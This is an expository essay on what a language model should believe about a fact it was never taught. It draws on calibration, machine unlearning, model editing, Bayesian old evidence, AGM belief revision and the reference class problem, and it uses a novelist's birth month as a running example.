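# What a model should believe about something it was never taught

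## What it means for a model to believe something and not to have been taught it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its knowledge comes from the text its developers trained it on, which has gaps. Developers also create gaps on purpose, for instance when a person uses a legal right to have personal data deleted. In either case, somebody has to decide what the model should believe and answer about something it has no knowledge of. The model's baseline belief is the set of probabilities it should give to the possible answers in that situation.

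A model's training text might give a novelist's country and the titles of her two forgotten books, but nothing else about her. If a user asks which month she was born in, the model has no evidence that favours any of the twelve for her in particular.

### From token probabilities to a birth month

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the last steps of the computation. The network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

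p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

x_k is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, a setting the user can change. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

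A birth month is not a token, though. "March", "In March" and "Her birthday is in March" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean the same thing:

P(March | question) = Σ p(reply | question), summed over every reply that means March

In practice they estimate the sum by sampling. They collect many replies at temperature 1, have a second model reduce each one to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 9 of 100 replies give the answer March, the model's probability for March is about 9 percent.

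A user sees only one reply, which is a single draw. The user can ask how sure the model is and get back "90%", but that figure is also generated text and need not match the probability behind the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced stated confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B to a signal that forms right after the answer, before any request for a rating. This signal explains variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. Researchers have not settled which of the two better matches how often the model is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

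A model's replies can also fail to match a distribution it can describe. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to output A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent. It output A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30. Their work on opinion surveys is a better test because the prompts there did not supply the numbers. A single request for a description of the public's answers produced figures about twice as close to the real results as pooling replies from 100 simulated respondents. A model might likewise describe births by month quite well and still give every user the same birth month for the novelist.

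### Whether these probabilities are beliefs

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences but the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual measurements could miss them even if they exist. One of their objections matters for the novelist. Suppose a model puts 70 percent on "Yes" and 12 percent on "probably". Both replies express an attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. "I don't know" raises the same difficulty, since a model could put 60 percent on it and either spread the other 40 evenly over the months or put all 40 on June. Dropping the non-answers and rescaling the rest gives a distribution over months but discards the 60 percent.

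*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more skeptical, claiming that if models have implicit beliefs at all, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, a model has no beliefs about the novelist, only about which words tend to follow her name.

Newer evidence supports using the word "belief", at least as a tool for prediction. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions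 ranked the cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and for weak models much less often. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other replies together. This can be consistent with the inflated confidence in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, because probabilities can rank cases well even when they are all far too high.

"Belief" here means the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, adding together the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing. It implies nothing about mental states. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything, but choosing a training target does not require settling that argument.

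### The kinds of training, and why three of them need a target

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The resulting base model's beliefs about the novelist come from that text, and nobody chooses them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even with error-free text, a well-trained base model would make errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where there is no pattern to learn. They also asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, so each reply was a hallucination, a false answer given as if it were known. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points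 out that a model can also hallucinate by repeating a common human misconception rather than by guessing.

Finetuning turns a base model into an assistant by training it further, on a smaller set of chosen examples or with rewards for good replies. This can change the model's beliefs as well as its manner. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on question answering when they replied without first writing out their reasoning. They measured probabilities by sampling the models' answers instead of using probabilities the models stated. If a calibrated model gives its most likely answer 70 percent of the time, that answer is right about 70 percent of the time. Finetuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. So a developer who wants a model to have a particular baseline belief can't count on finetuning to preserve it, even if pretraining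 happened to produce it.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) set out the standard vocabulary. The forget set is the data to remove, the retain set is everything else, and the usual comparison is a retrained model, built from scratch on the retain set alone. Suppose the novelist's birthday, in March, was in the training text and she wants it removed. A simple method lowers the probability of "March". If that probability was 95 percent, most of it has to move to other tokens, and the method doesn't specify which. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, warn that it may move to a single token, such as a close synonym. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gibberish that some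 unlearned models produce to the same omission, because earlier methods never specified what the model should output after unlearning.

Abstention training teaches a model to say when it doesn't know an answer. A refusal is any declining to answer, including for safety; an abstention is a refusal because the model doesn't know. (*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both.) *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the common recipe, which is to ask the model questions, sort them by whether it answers correctly, and finetune it to decline the ones it gets wrong. This sorting implicitly assumes a baseline for how often guesses would be correct. A model with no knowledge of anyone's birthday still names the right month about once in twelve tries, and on yes-or-no questions blind guessing succeeds half the time. Fifty percent correct is therefore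 strong evidence of knowledge for birth months but no evidence for yes-or-no questions. A developer who sets the cutoff without a baseline will train the model to answer questions it is guessing at, or to decline questions it can answer.

Calibration training works on the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for being right and penalises it by the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence q that it states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

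(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p. A model that names a month for the novelist with nothing to go on is right about one time in twelve, so it should state about 8 percent. Its expected penalty is then 0.08; at a stated 90 percent it would be 0.74. But "one time in twelve" is a frequency over some group of people, and somebody has to pick the group, which philosophers call the reference class.

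### Four targets for one question

At least four targets are possible for the model's belief about the novelist's birth month. The model could give each month a probability of one in twelve. It could follow the pattern of births in her country, which might be 10 percent in September, 7 percent in February and 8.3 percent in each of the other months (these figures are invented). It could guess confidently, for example by putting 90 percent on June. Or it could answer "I don't know".

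| Target | June | September | What users read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in twelve | 8.3% | 8.3% | A month that changes from one try to the next |
| Country pattern | 8.3% | 10% | A changing month, September slightly more often |
| Confident guess | 90% | 0.9% | June, nearly every time |
| "I don't know" | Not specified | Not specified | "I don't know" |

Researchers have treated each of these as ignorance, though they don't always use that word. Zhai and colleagues link "true ignorance" to maximum entropy, the state in which all options are equally probable. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise gives each of C possible outputs probability 1/C, "as if it has no prior knowledge".

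The same work offers an alternative close to the country pattern, a target computed from held-out cases that the model never trained on, but does not call it ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses the word for a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text. Such a model keeps everything else it learned. By the same reasoning, a model that never saw the novelist's birthday would still have learned whatever its training text implies about births in her country, and should lean very slightly towards September. Triantafillou and colleagues make the general point that unlearning in the standard sense removes only the extra knowledge that came from the forget set.

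Some papers also defend the confident guess. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely people use the term "machine unlearning", accepts that a retrained model may give plausible wrong answers because it lacks the evidence, and treats them as an expected result of removing information. *TULIP* (2026) describes its own method's "plausible but incorrect" answers as like those of a model that never saw the data, and regards refusals as a departure from the goal. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They consider an invented substitute dishonest, and use "honest ignorance" to mean acknowledging the gap and sticking to that when the user asks again. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) also uses "honest ignorance" for this ideal. So if the novelist's model replies "June", *TULIP* would count the answer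 as a success, while Gu and colleagues would count it as a failure.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating a model's belief and its answer as competing alternatives. "I don't know" is an answer, and a model could give it while holding any of the three distributions over months, or while still putting 95 percent on March. Gu and colleagues found something close to this with one method, which produced frequent refusals while the model kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They set targets for both belief and answer, aiming for chance-level accuracy on four-option questions and an admission of ignorance in free conversation. The flat target has the opposite problem, because a model that gives every month exactly one chance in twelve but has to name one will do so as fluently as if it knew.

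How much the targets differ depends on the question. Births are spread so evenly over the year that giving each month a one-in-twelve chance is almost the same as using the pattern in the novelist's country. For her native language, an even spread over thousands of languages would be absurd, while her country may determine the answer almost completely.

The choice also affects leakage, which is what an outsider can learn from a model's answers about the data it was trained on or made to forget. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) found that a classifier that had unlearned examples by training on random labels was far less certain about them than a retrained model. The extra uncertainty may itself give information about the forgotten data. If a model follows the country pattern for every other obscure writer but spreads its probability evenly across the possible answers for one, an outsider could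 infer that she asked to be deleted.

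## Deciding which knowledge to imagine away

A model that was never taught the novelist's birth month may still have learned a good deal that bears on it. We have to decide how much of that other knowledge to imagine away along with the birth month before we can say what the model should believe.

### Four scopes for one birthday

Suppose three documents in the training text contain evidence about her birthday. An encyclopedia entry about her and a newspaper profile both give the month as March. The third document is the programme of a literary festival, which is mostly about other writers but lists a reading by her on her birthday. It doesn't give the date of the reading, but the festival runs from 25 March to 5 April. Trained on all three documents, the model assigns a 95 percent probability to March.

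"Never taught" could mean that the model lacks one record, such as the encyclopedia entry. The profile still gives the month, so the model's belief should hardly change. The phrase could also mean that the model lacks every page about her, which leaves the festival programme. Seven of the festival's twelve days fall in March and five in April, so the model should put about 58 percent on March and 42 percent on April. If the model lacks anything that would let it infer the month, the programme is gone too, leaving only the pattern of births in her country. In the broadest sense, the model lacks the concept of a birthday. It might still have learned the names of the months, but it could then only treat them all alike. If it had no concept of a month either, it would have no options to spread its probability over.

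| What developers remove | What still bears on the question | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Profile, programme, births in her country | About 95% | Under 1% |
| Every page about her | Programme, births in her country | 58% | 0% |
| Everything that points to the month | Births in her country | 8.3% | 10% |
| The concept of a birthday | Names of the months | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A developer who picks a forget set also picks a scope, perhaps without noticing. If the forget set contains only the encyclopedia entry, a model retrained without it will still answer "March", and an unlearned model that does the same fully meets the usual standard, though the novelist would probably not agree that it had forgotten her birthday. Wider scopes remove more unrelated knowledge. The festival programme is mostly about other people, so forgetting it would mostly remove information about them,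 and a model without the concept of a birthday would be useless for thousands of unrelated questions.

For the scope that covers inference, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an exact definition. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. Unlearning is deep if the rules in R can't derive the target from what is left of K after removing U. It is superficial if the target is gone but the remaining facts still imply it. Suppose the model also knows that the novelist has a twin brother and that he was born in March. Deleting only her birthday would then be superficial, and deep unlearning would also have to remove at least one of the facts about her brother. The definition has a gap, because it covers only facts that imply the target. The festival programme makes March likely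 without implying it, so deep unlearning could leave it in place.

Choosing how much knowledge to remove doesn't guarantee that unlearning will remove that much. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes unlearning on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, after six different sequences of earlier training. Deep forgetting, in the paper's narrower sense, makes reasonable paraphrases of the deleted material improbable as well as the original wording. By the tenth pass of unlearning, two of the training sequences had led to deep forgetting and four to superficial forgetting. A developer therefore can't tell from the unlearning method alone how much it will remove.

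### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to explain how a known fact can support a new theory. On the Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory T if learning E makes T more probable. The new probability comes from Bayes's theorem:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

Clark Glymour showed in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) that this fails when E is already known. Astronomers had known since the mid-nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as powerful support. But they were already certain of the anomaly, so P(E) was 1, and therefore P(E | T) was too. By the formula, P(T | E) then equals P(T), so the anomaly gave Einstein's theory no support. Even if they were only nearly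 certain, with P(E) at 0.98, and the theory implies E, its probability goes up by a factor of only 1/0.98, or about 2 percent.

The natural reply is to use the probability that someone would have given E if they hadn't known it. Colin Howson developed this reply in the 1980s and defended it in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991). *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger 2015) explains that Howson subtracts E from the person's background knowledge and asks how much learning E would then change their odds on T. This works well for coins. If three tosses give two heads and a tail, people evaluate the hypothesis that the coin is fair using the probability that result had before the tosses, which is 3/8 if the coin is fair, rather than the probability of 1 it has once they know it.

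Glymour accepted the coin case but doubted that Mercury was like it. Le Verrier first calculated the anomaly, and around 1890 Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger value. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Eric Doolittle used a different method and got nearly the same value as Newcomb. Physicists didn't go from not knowing to knowing at any single moment, so there is no obvious earlier belief to return to. Going back further also means taking on other beliefs from that period. If someone had measured the bending of starlight by the sun in 1900, a physicist who imagined the measurement away would have to choose a period to return to, and a nineteenth-century physicist might have expected some bending anyway.

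Charles Chihara raised a logical objection in 1987. Philosophers usually assume that a person's background knowledge contains everything that follows from it, so nobody can subtract E by itself, because other beliefs will still imply it. According to Suzuki's *The Old Evidence Problem and AGM Theory* (2005), Howson deletes everything that depends on E, and Chihara objects that it isn't clear what would be left. John Earman's 1992 book on Bayesian confirmation was also dismissive of the counterfactual reply. Sprenger agrees with Howson that confirmation is about counterfactual beliefs, but finds this counterfactual too indefinite to show whether Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory strongly, weakly or not at all.

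Even a definite list of rival theories doesn't settle P(E), the probability of the anomaly. Suppose the older theories have a probability of 60 percent and make the anomaly 10 percent likely, while the new theory has a probability of 20 percent and implies it. The other 20 percent belongs to theories nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how likely they make the anomaly. Leaving them out gives P(E) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26. The new theory then rises to 77 percent and the older ones fall to 23 percent. Those add up to 100 percent, so the theories nobody has thought of have dropped from 20 percent to zero, although no evidence counted against them. Glymour proves in general that shortcuts like this make a person's probabilities inconsistent.

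He also found a procedure that does keep them consistent, and it carries over to the novelist. Richard Jeffrey's rule for changing the probability of one statement adjusts every other statement S to match. If h is the new probability of March, then

P′(S) = h × P(S | March) + (1 − h) × P(S | not March)

Let S be "she was born in the first three months of the year", and suppose the model's beliefs about the other months follow the country pattern. If she wasn't born in March, S has a probability of about 17 percent. When the model gives March a probability of 95 percent, S is at 96 percent. When March falls to 8.3 percent, S should fall to about 24 percent. An unlearning method that lowers March but leaves S at 96 percent makes the model inconsistent and lets an outsider easily narrow down the month. But Jeffrey's rule needs h as an input and doesn't provide a way to determine it.

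Howson later gave up the counterfactual reply. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) he accepts that some evidence is too entangled with other knowledge to remove cleanly. He adds that the reply is inconsistent, because someone whose probabilities express their actual beliefs must give probability 1 to whatever they are certain of. He now prefers to ask how strongly a stated body of information supports E, regardless of what anyone believes. For Mercury, he leaves the anomaly out of that information and treats Newton's theory as the only serious rival. Climenhaga (2024), in *Epistemic Probabilities are Degrees of Support, not Degrees of (Rational) Belief*, also argues that old evidence favours this reading of probability. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, and Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, say many still regard the problem as among the most pressing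 for Bayesian accounts of science.

Howson's later view is more useful than his earlier one for setting a baseline belief, because a developer doesn't have to guess what the model would have believed in some alternative history. They can list the information that stays in and estimate how probable it makes each month. Deciding what to include is still hard, but other people can inspect the list and disagree with it.

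### Giving up a belief with the least loss

Chihara's objection is about how to remove one belief from a set in which beliefs imply each other. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a general theory of such changes, which philosophers call AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), revised in July 2026, explains it in detail. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything its members imply. Removing a sentence p is called contraction, written K ÷ p. Contraction should leave a subset of K that does not imply p, and should remove no more than necessary.

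Suppose a model believes that the novelist has a twin brother, that he was born in March, and that twins share a birth month. To stop believing that she was born in March, it has to give up one of these beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The AGM method is therefore to take all the largest parts of K that don't imply p, select the best of them, and keep only what the selected parts have in common. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry, and giving up the least useful first. Under that ranking, the model would normally keep the general rule about twins and give up a single fact about the brother.

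Losing as little as possible is a poor goal if a model takes it literally. We can treat K as the set of possible worlds that fit a person's beliefs. Giving up the belief that she was born in March then means admitting some worlds in which she was born in another month. The smallest possible change admits exactly one, so the model would end up certain that she was born either in March or in, say, June. The opposite extreme admits every world in which she wasn't born in March, including worlds where Paris isn't the capital of France, and the model loses nearly everything else it knew. AGM allows both extremes and everything between them. It also deals only in full belief, so it can't determine whether the probability of September should be 8 or 10 percent.

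The theory places six requirements on contraction. Five of them are fairly tame:

- The result includes everything it implies.
- It doesn't imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- It contains no new beliefs.
- It is the same as K if K didn't contain p.
- It is the same for any two sentences that are logically equivalent.

The sixth, the recovery postulate, is meant to prevent needless losses. It requires that if someone removes p and then adds it back, they regain every belief they started with:

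K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

This sounds right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it. Sven Ove Hansson's example about Cleopatra shows how it can fail:

1. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. It follows that she had a child.
2. A friend who knows the subject explains that the book is a novel. The reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Both the son and the daughter have to go, since either would imply a child.
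3. A reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child, and the reader adds that belief back.
4. By the recovery postulate, the reader must now believe again that she had a son and a daughter. But the only source for either was the novel.

The problem comes from a belief that the reader wouldn't think to mention. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "if she had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so recovery requires keeping it in step 2. In step 3, it combines with the new information and restores the belief that she had a son. A matching conditional restores the belief that she had a daughter.

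An unlearned model could have the same fault. Suppose developers remove everything about the season of the novelist's birth, but the model keeps the equivalent of "if she was born in spring, it was in March". When a user mentions that she was born in spring, the model can infer the month. A model that had never learned when she was born would give March, April and May a probability of about one third each.

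Hansson and others avoid the problem by working with belief bases, which contain only the beliefs a person holds independently and leave out whatever follows from them. The reader's base contains the son and the daughter. Contraction removes both and leaves no conditional behind, so adding "she had a child" brings back only that belief. Retraining without certain documents should work in much the same way, because no document contained the conditional about spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists as an open problem how to define a plausible contraction without recovery for sets of beliefs that include all their consequences. The best-known attempt has the bizarre result that if a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of those beliefs can't be given up without losing the other.

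Belief bases also give a procedure for deep unlearning. A kernel is a minimal group of beliefs that implies the target, such as the three about the twins. To remove the target, one finds every kernel and removes at least one belief from each. Suzuki uses a probabilistic version of AGM to answer Chihara, treating Howson's counterfactual beliefs as a contraction of the actual ones. This makes the operation well defined, but someone still has to choose which beliefs to remove.

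### Belief revision in language models

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) applied this literature to language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Model editing changes a trained model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. They argue that model editing is belief revision, and list twelve open problems with it.

Five of the problems concern what a correct edit would be. How a model should respond to new information depends on its background beliefs, which researchers rarely check. Many edits also leave several possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, a model has little reason to prefer one new address over another. Hase and colleagues point out that this happens whenever someone tells a model that a former truth is false, and unlearning often puts a developer in much the same position. Edits with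 drastic consequences, such as telling a model that the moon is made of cheese, are even harder to evaluate. Edits also usually come without a source or context that would show how far to trust them. Finally, working out all the consequences of an edit takes computation that a model might better use for something else.

Three more problems concern the tests. People can't easily say how much one fact should change the probability of another, many test statements are vague, and most tests measure whether researchers can change a correct answer to a false one, although the practical need is to correct errors. The last four concern whether a model has beliefs to edit. A language model might imitate many different authors instead of holding views of its own, or it might be closer to a database. Nothing in its training clearly taught it to revise beliefs. And because a model's stated confidence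 can differ from the probability behind its answer, an edit could change only one of them.

To avoid the labelling problem, they built a small world in which the right answer can be calculated. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 facts. Some properties made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on these sentences, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

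Alongside it they fitted a Bayesian model that counts sentences. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds the real ones:

P(answer) = (1 + times seen) / (number of possible answers + total times seen)

When one property depends on another, its probability is an average over the possible values of the other. For example, the probability that someone is an architect is the sum, over all schools, of the probability that they went to that school times the share of its former students who are architects. An edit counts as extra observations, either 1,000 or as many as it takes to reach a probability of 95 percent. This gives an exact target for every related belief after the edit.

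Hase and colleagues then made 5,000 edits by finetuning a small set of added parameters, a method they describe as competitive with the best editing techniques. The model completed the edited sentence correctly every time, and facts about other people barely changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same person, the model gave the right answer only 1 percent of the time. Its probabilities for those answers were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit. In one case, they changed a writer's place of education, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but still gave the old occupation. It also didn't accept the statement that the new fact "is true".

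The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger one might do better. They replaced facts rather than deleting them, so the result is only indirect evidence about unlearning. It does show that a model can give exactly the intended answer to one question while its related beliefs remain unchanged. In the novelist's case, a model might no longer give March as her birth month but still list her as an Aries.

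An editor who changes a fact follows its consequences, but someone deleting a fact also has to trace it back to whatever supports it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats choosing which supporting facts to cut as the central difficulty. It also criticises two widely used unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, for not checking whether a model can rebuild the deleted fact from related knowledge.

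The Bayesian model counts sentences, so deleting knowledge from it only requires subtracting observations. If the training text gave the novelist's birth month 36 times, always as March, the formula puts March at 37/48, or 77 percent. Removing one of those sentences leaves it at 77 percent, and removing all 36 lowers it to 1/12. Every month then has the same probability because of the imaginary observations that the researchers put in at the start. The formula doesn't use data on when other people in her country were born. Hase and colleagues suggest a richer version that would share evidence between similar cases, such as graduates of Harvard and graduates of Yale. Whoever builds it will have to decide which cases are similar enough.

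## Choosing a comparison group, and what to believe when none is right

Deciding which cases are similar enough is an old problem. Venn's *The Logic of Chance* (1866) treats probability as a property of a long series of cases, such as tosses of a penny or deaths in a mortality register. Nobody can predict an individual case, but the proportions become steadier as the series grows. If eight in ten men aged fifty live another ten years, that figure describes the whole series of fifty-year-old men.

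People usually start with one man and have to find a series for him. Venn's example was John Smith, who is fifty, has tuberculosis and comes from a northern climate. Each of these facts puts him in a different group, and Venn considered the choice between them "altogether arbitrary". Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). The same problem arises with the novelist. She belongs to several classes, including people born in her country, people born in her village, eldest children and published writers, and births in each may follow a different pattern.

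### Alfred at the rodeo

In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which most spectators had slipped in without paying. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2018) adapts the case so that the reference classes conflict. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of them paid. The question is how probable it is that Alfred, a Canadian former scout, didn't pay.

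| Class | Members | Didn't pay | Probability for Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stands | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Former scouts | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

All three frequencies are correct. Bolinger concludes that we need a reason to think a class is relevant before we adopt its frequency as our degree of belief.

We would most like to use the class of Canadian former scouts. Nobody has counted them, but the totals limit how many there could be. Nine scouts and 2 Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in all, so at least one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. There could be one or two such people who paid, and at most one who didn't, so the share of Canadian former scouts who didn't pay is 0, 1/3 or 1/2. Neither 0.99 nor 0.1 is possible. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell the case and add that Alfred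 is the only Canadian former scout. They mean to show that there are no data for the most specific class, but this detail implies that Alfred paid, because at least one Canadian former scout did.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Thorn illustrates it in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with a dachshund called Flint. If we know what share of dogs have fleas and what share of dachshunds do, we should use the figure for dachshunds to judge how likely Flint is to have them.

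The rule would have prevented a mistake at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman there ordered the historian John Hope Franklin to fetch her coat, apparently because he was black and so were nearly all the attendants. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin didn't, so none of the black men without uniforms were attendants. Roth and Tolbert likewise suggest she should have gone by his clothes.

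Thorn describes several kinds of case that the rule handles badly, including overlapping classes. Suppose that 60 percent of small-breed dogs live at least twelve years, but only 40 percent of boarhounds do. Dachshunds belong to both classes, and neither class contains the other, so there is no narrowest class. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases. Thorn thinks it reasonable to put Flint's chance of living that long between 0.4 and 0.6 if we have no other relevant frequencies.

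That range is only a default, because the frequency in an overlap can lie outside the frequencies of the two classes. Scouts and Canadians both paid far more often than the rest of the crowd, and someone who is both might be likelier still to have paid. We can work this out if we treat the counts as estimates and assume that the two traits are independent among payers and among non-payers. The odds that Alfred didn't pay are then

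(990/10) × (1/990)/(9/10) × (1/990)/(2/10) = 1/1,782

or about 0.06 percent. This is far below both 0.1 and 0.33, but it depends on an assumption about independence that the statistics can't confirm.

Another difficulty is that the narrowest class containing Flint contains only Flint. The frequency of long-lived dogs in it is either 0 or 1, and we don't know which. Henry Kyburg's solution was to state what we know about each frequency as a range. A narrower class then overrides a broader one only if the broader one's range doesn't fit inside the narrower one's. The range for Flint alone is 0 to 1, and every other range fits inside it, so this class never overrides a broader one.

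Kyburg's approach also helps with small samples. If 4 of 20 sampled births in the novelist's village were in September, the estimated village rate is 20 percent, but a standard 95 percent interval runs from 8 to 42 percent. The country's rate of 10 percent falls within that interval, so we should keep the country figure. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition still allows some inferences it ought to block, and proposes a different condition. Insurers avoid choosing between the two figures by blending them.

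People can also construct misleading classes on purpose. One such class consists of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but that frequency is obviously no evidence about whether Flint will. Philosophers usually exclude such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, which support generalisations to new cases. Thorn complains that these philosophers have not explained the term, and offers criteria for when a statistic is relevant.

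### Homogeneous and relevant classes

Wesley Salmon proposed a different rule in the 1970s, which is to use the broadest homogeneous class. A class R is homogeneous for an outcome T if no further division changes the frequency:

P(T | R and S) = P(T | R), for every admissible property S

He asked for the broadest such class so that irrelevant details wouldn't make it smaller. Atoms of a radioactive isotope are the standard example. As far as physicists know, nothing about an individual atom makes it more or less likely than the others to decay in the next hour.

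"Admissible" is an important restriction. Dividing the rodeo crowd into people who paid and people who didn't gives frequencies of 0 and 1, so without a restriction no mixed class would ever be homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert point out a further problem, which is that finite data can't identify or verify a homogeneous class, because the definition covers every possible division. Thirty yes-or-no traits are enough to divide people into more than a billion groups, most of which would be empty or nearly so in any country's birth records. (They also argue that data can settle most conflicts between models that make many predictions at once, but not a conflict about one person.)

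It is much easier to show that a class isn't homogeneous than that it is. If births peak in September in the north of the novelist's country and in March in the south, the national pattern is wrong for anyone whose region we know. So Salmon's rule is more useful for criticising a proposed class than for finding one.

Causal knowledge can shorten the search for a comparison group. In Bolinger's example of a biopsy, doctors know enough about disease to use the size and shape of a growth and ignore the day of the week it was discovered. This is harder with groups of people, especially for things they choose. Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss, argue that we must always allow for the possibility that a person will act differently from others in the same class. Nobody chooses their birth month, so this objection hardly affects our question about the novelist, though it would matter more if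 we were asking how she votes.

### Why other theories of probability don't avoid the problem

Reichenbach thought that probabilities are frequencies, and philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as an objection to that theory in particular. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the main alternatives have their own versions of it:

- On the classical theory, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. It depends on how we divide the possibilities into cases.
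- On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a statement. It depends on which evidence we count.
- On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. For John Smith, the set-up could be a man of fifty or a man of fifty with tuberculosis.
- On the subjective theory, a probability is someone's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, there is no reference class problem, but any number for Alfred is then as good as any other. If beliefs also have to match frequencies, we are back to asking which frequencies.

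Hájek calls the interpretations of probability that escape the reference class problem "no-theory theories", because they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on this argument. It argues that interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief can't solve the problem, because we must still decide which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

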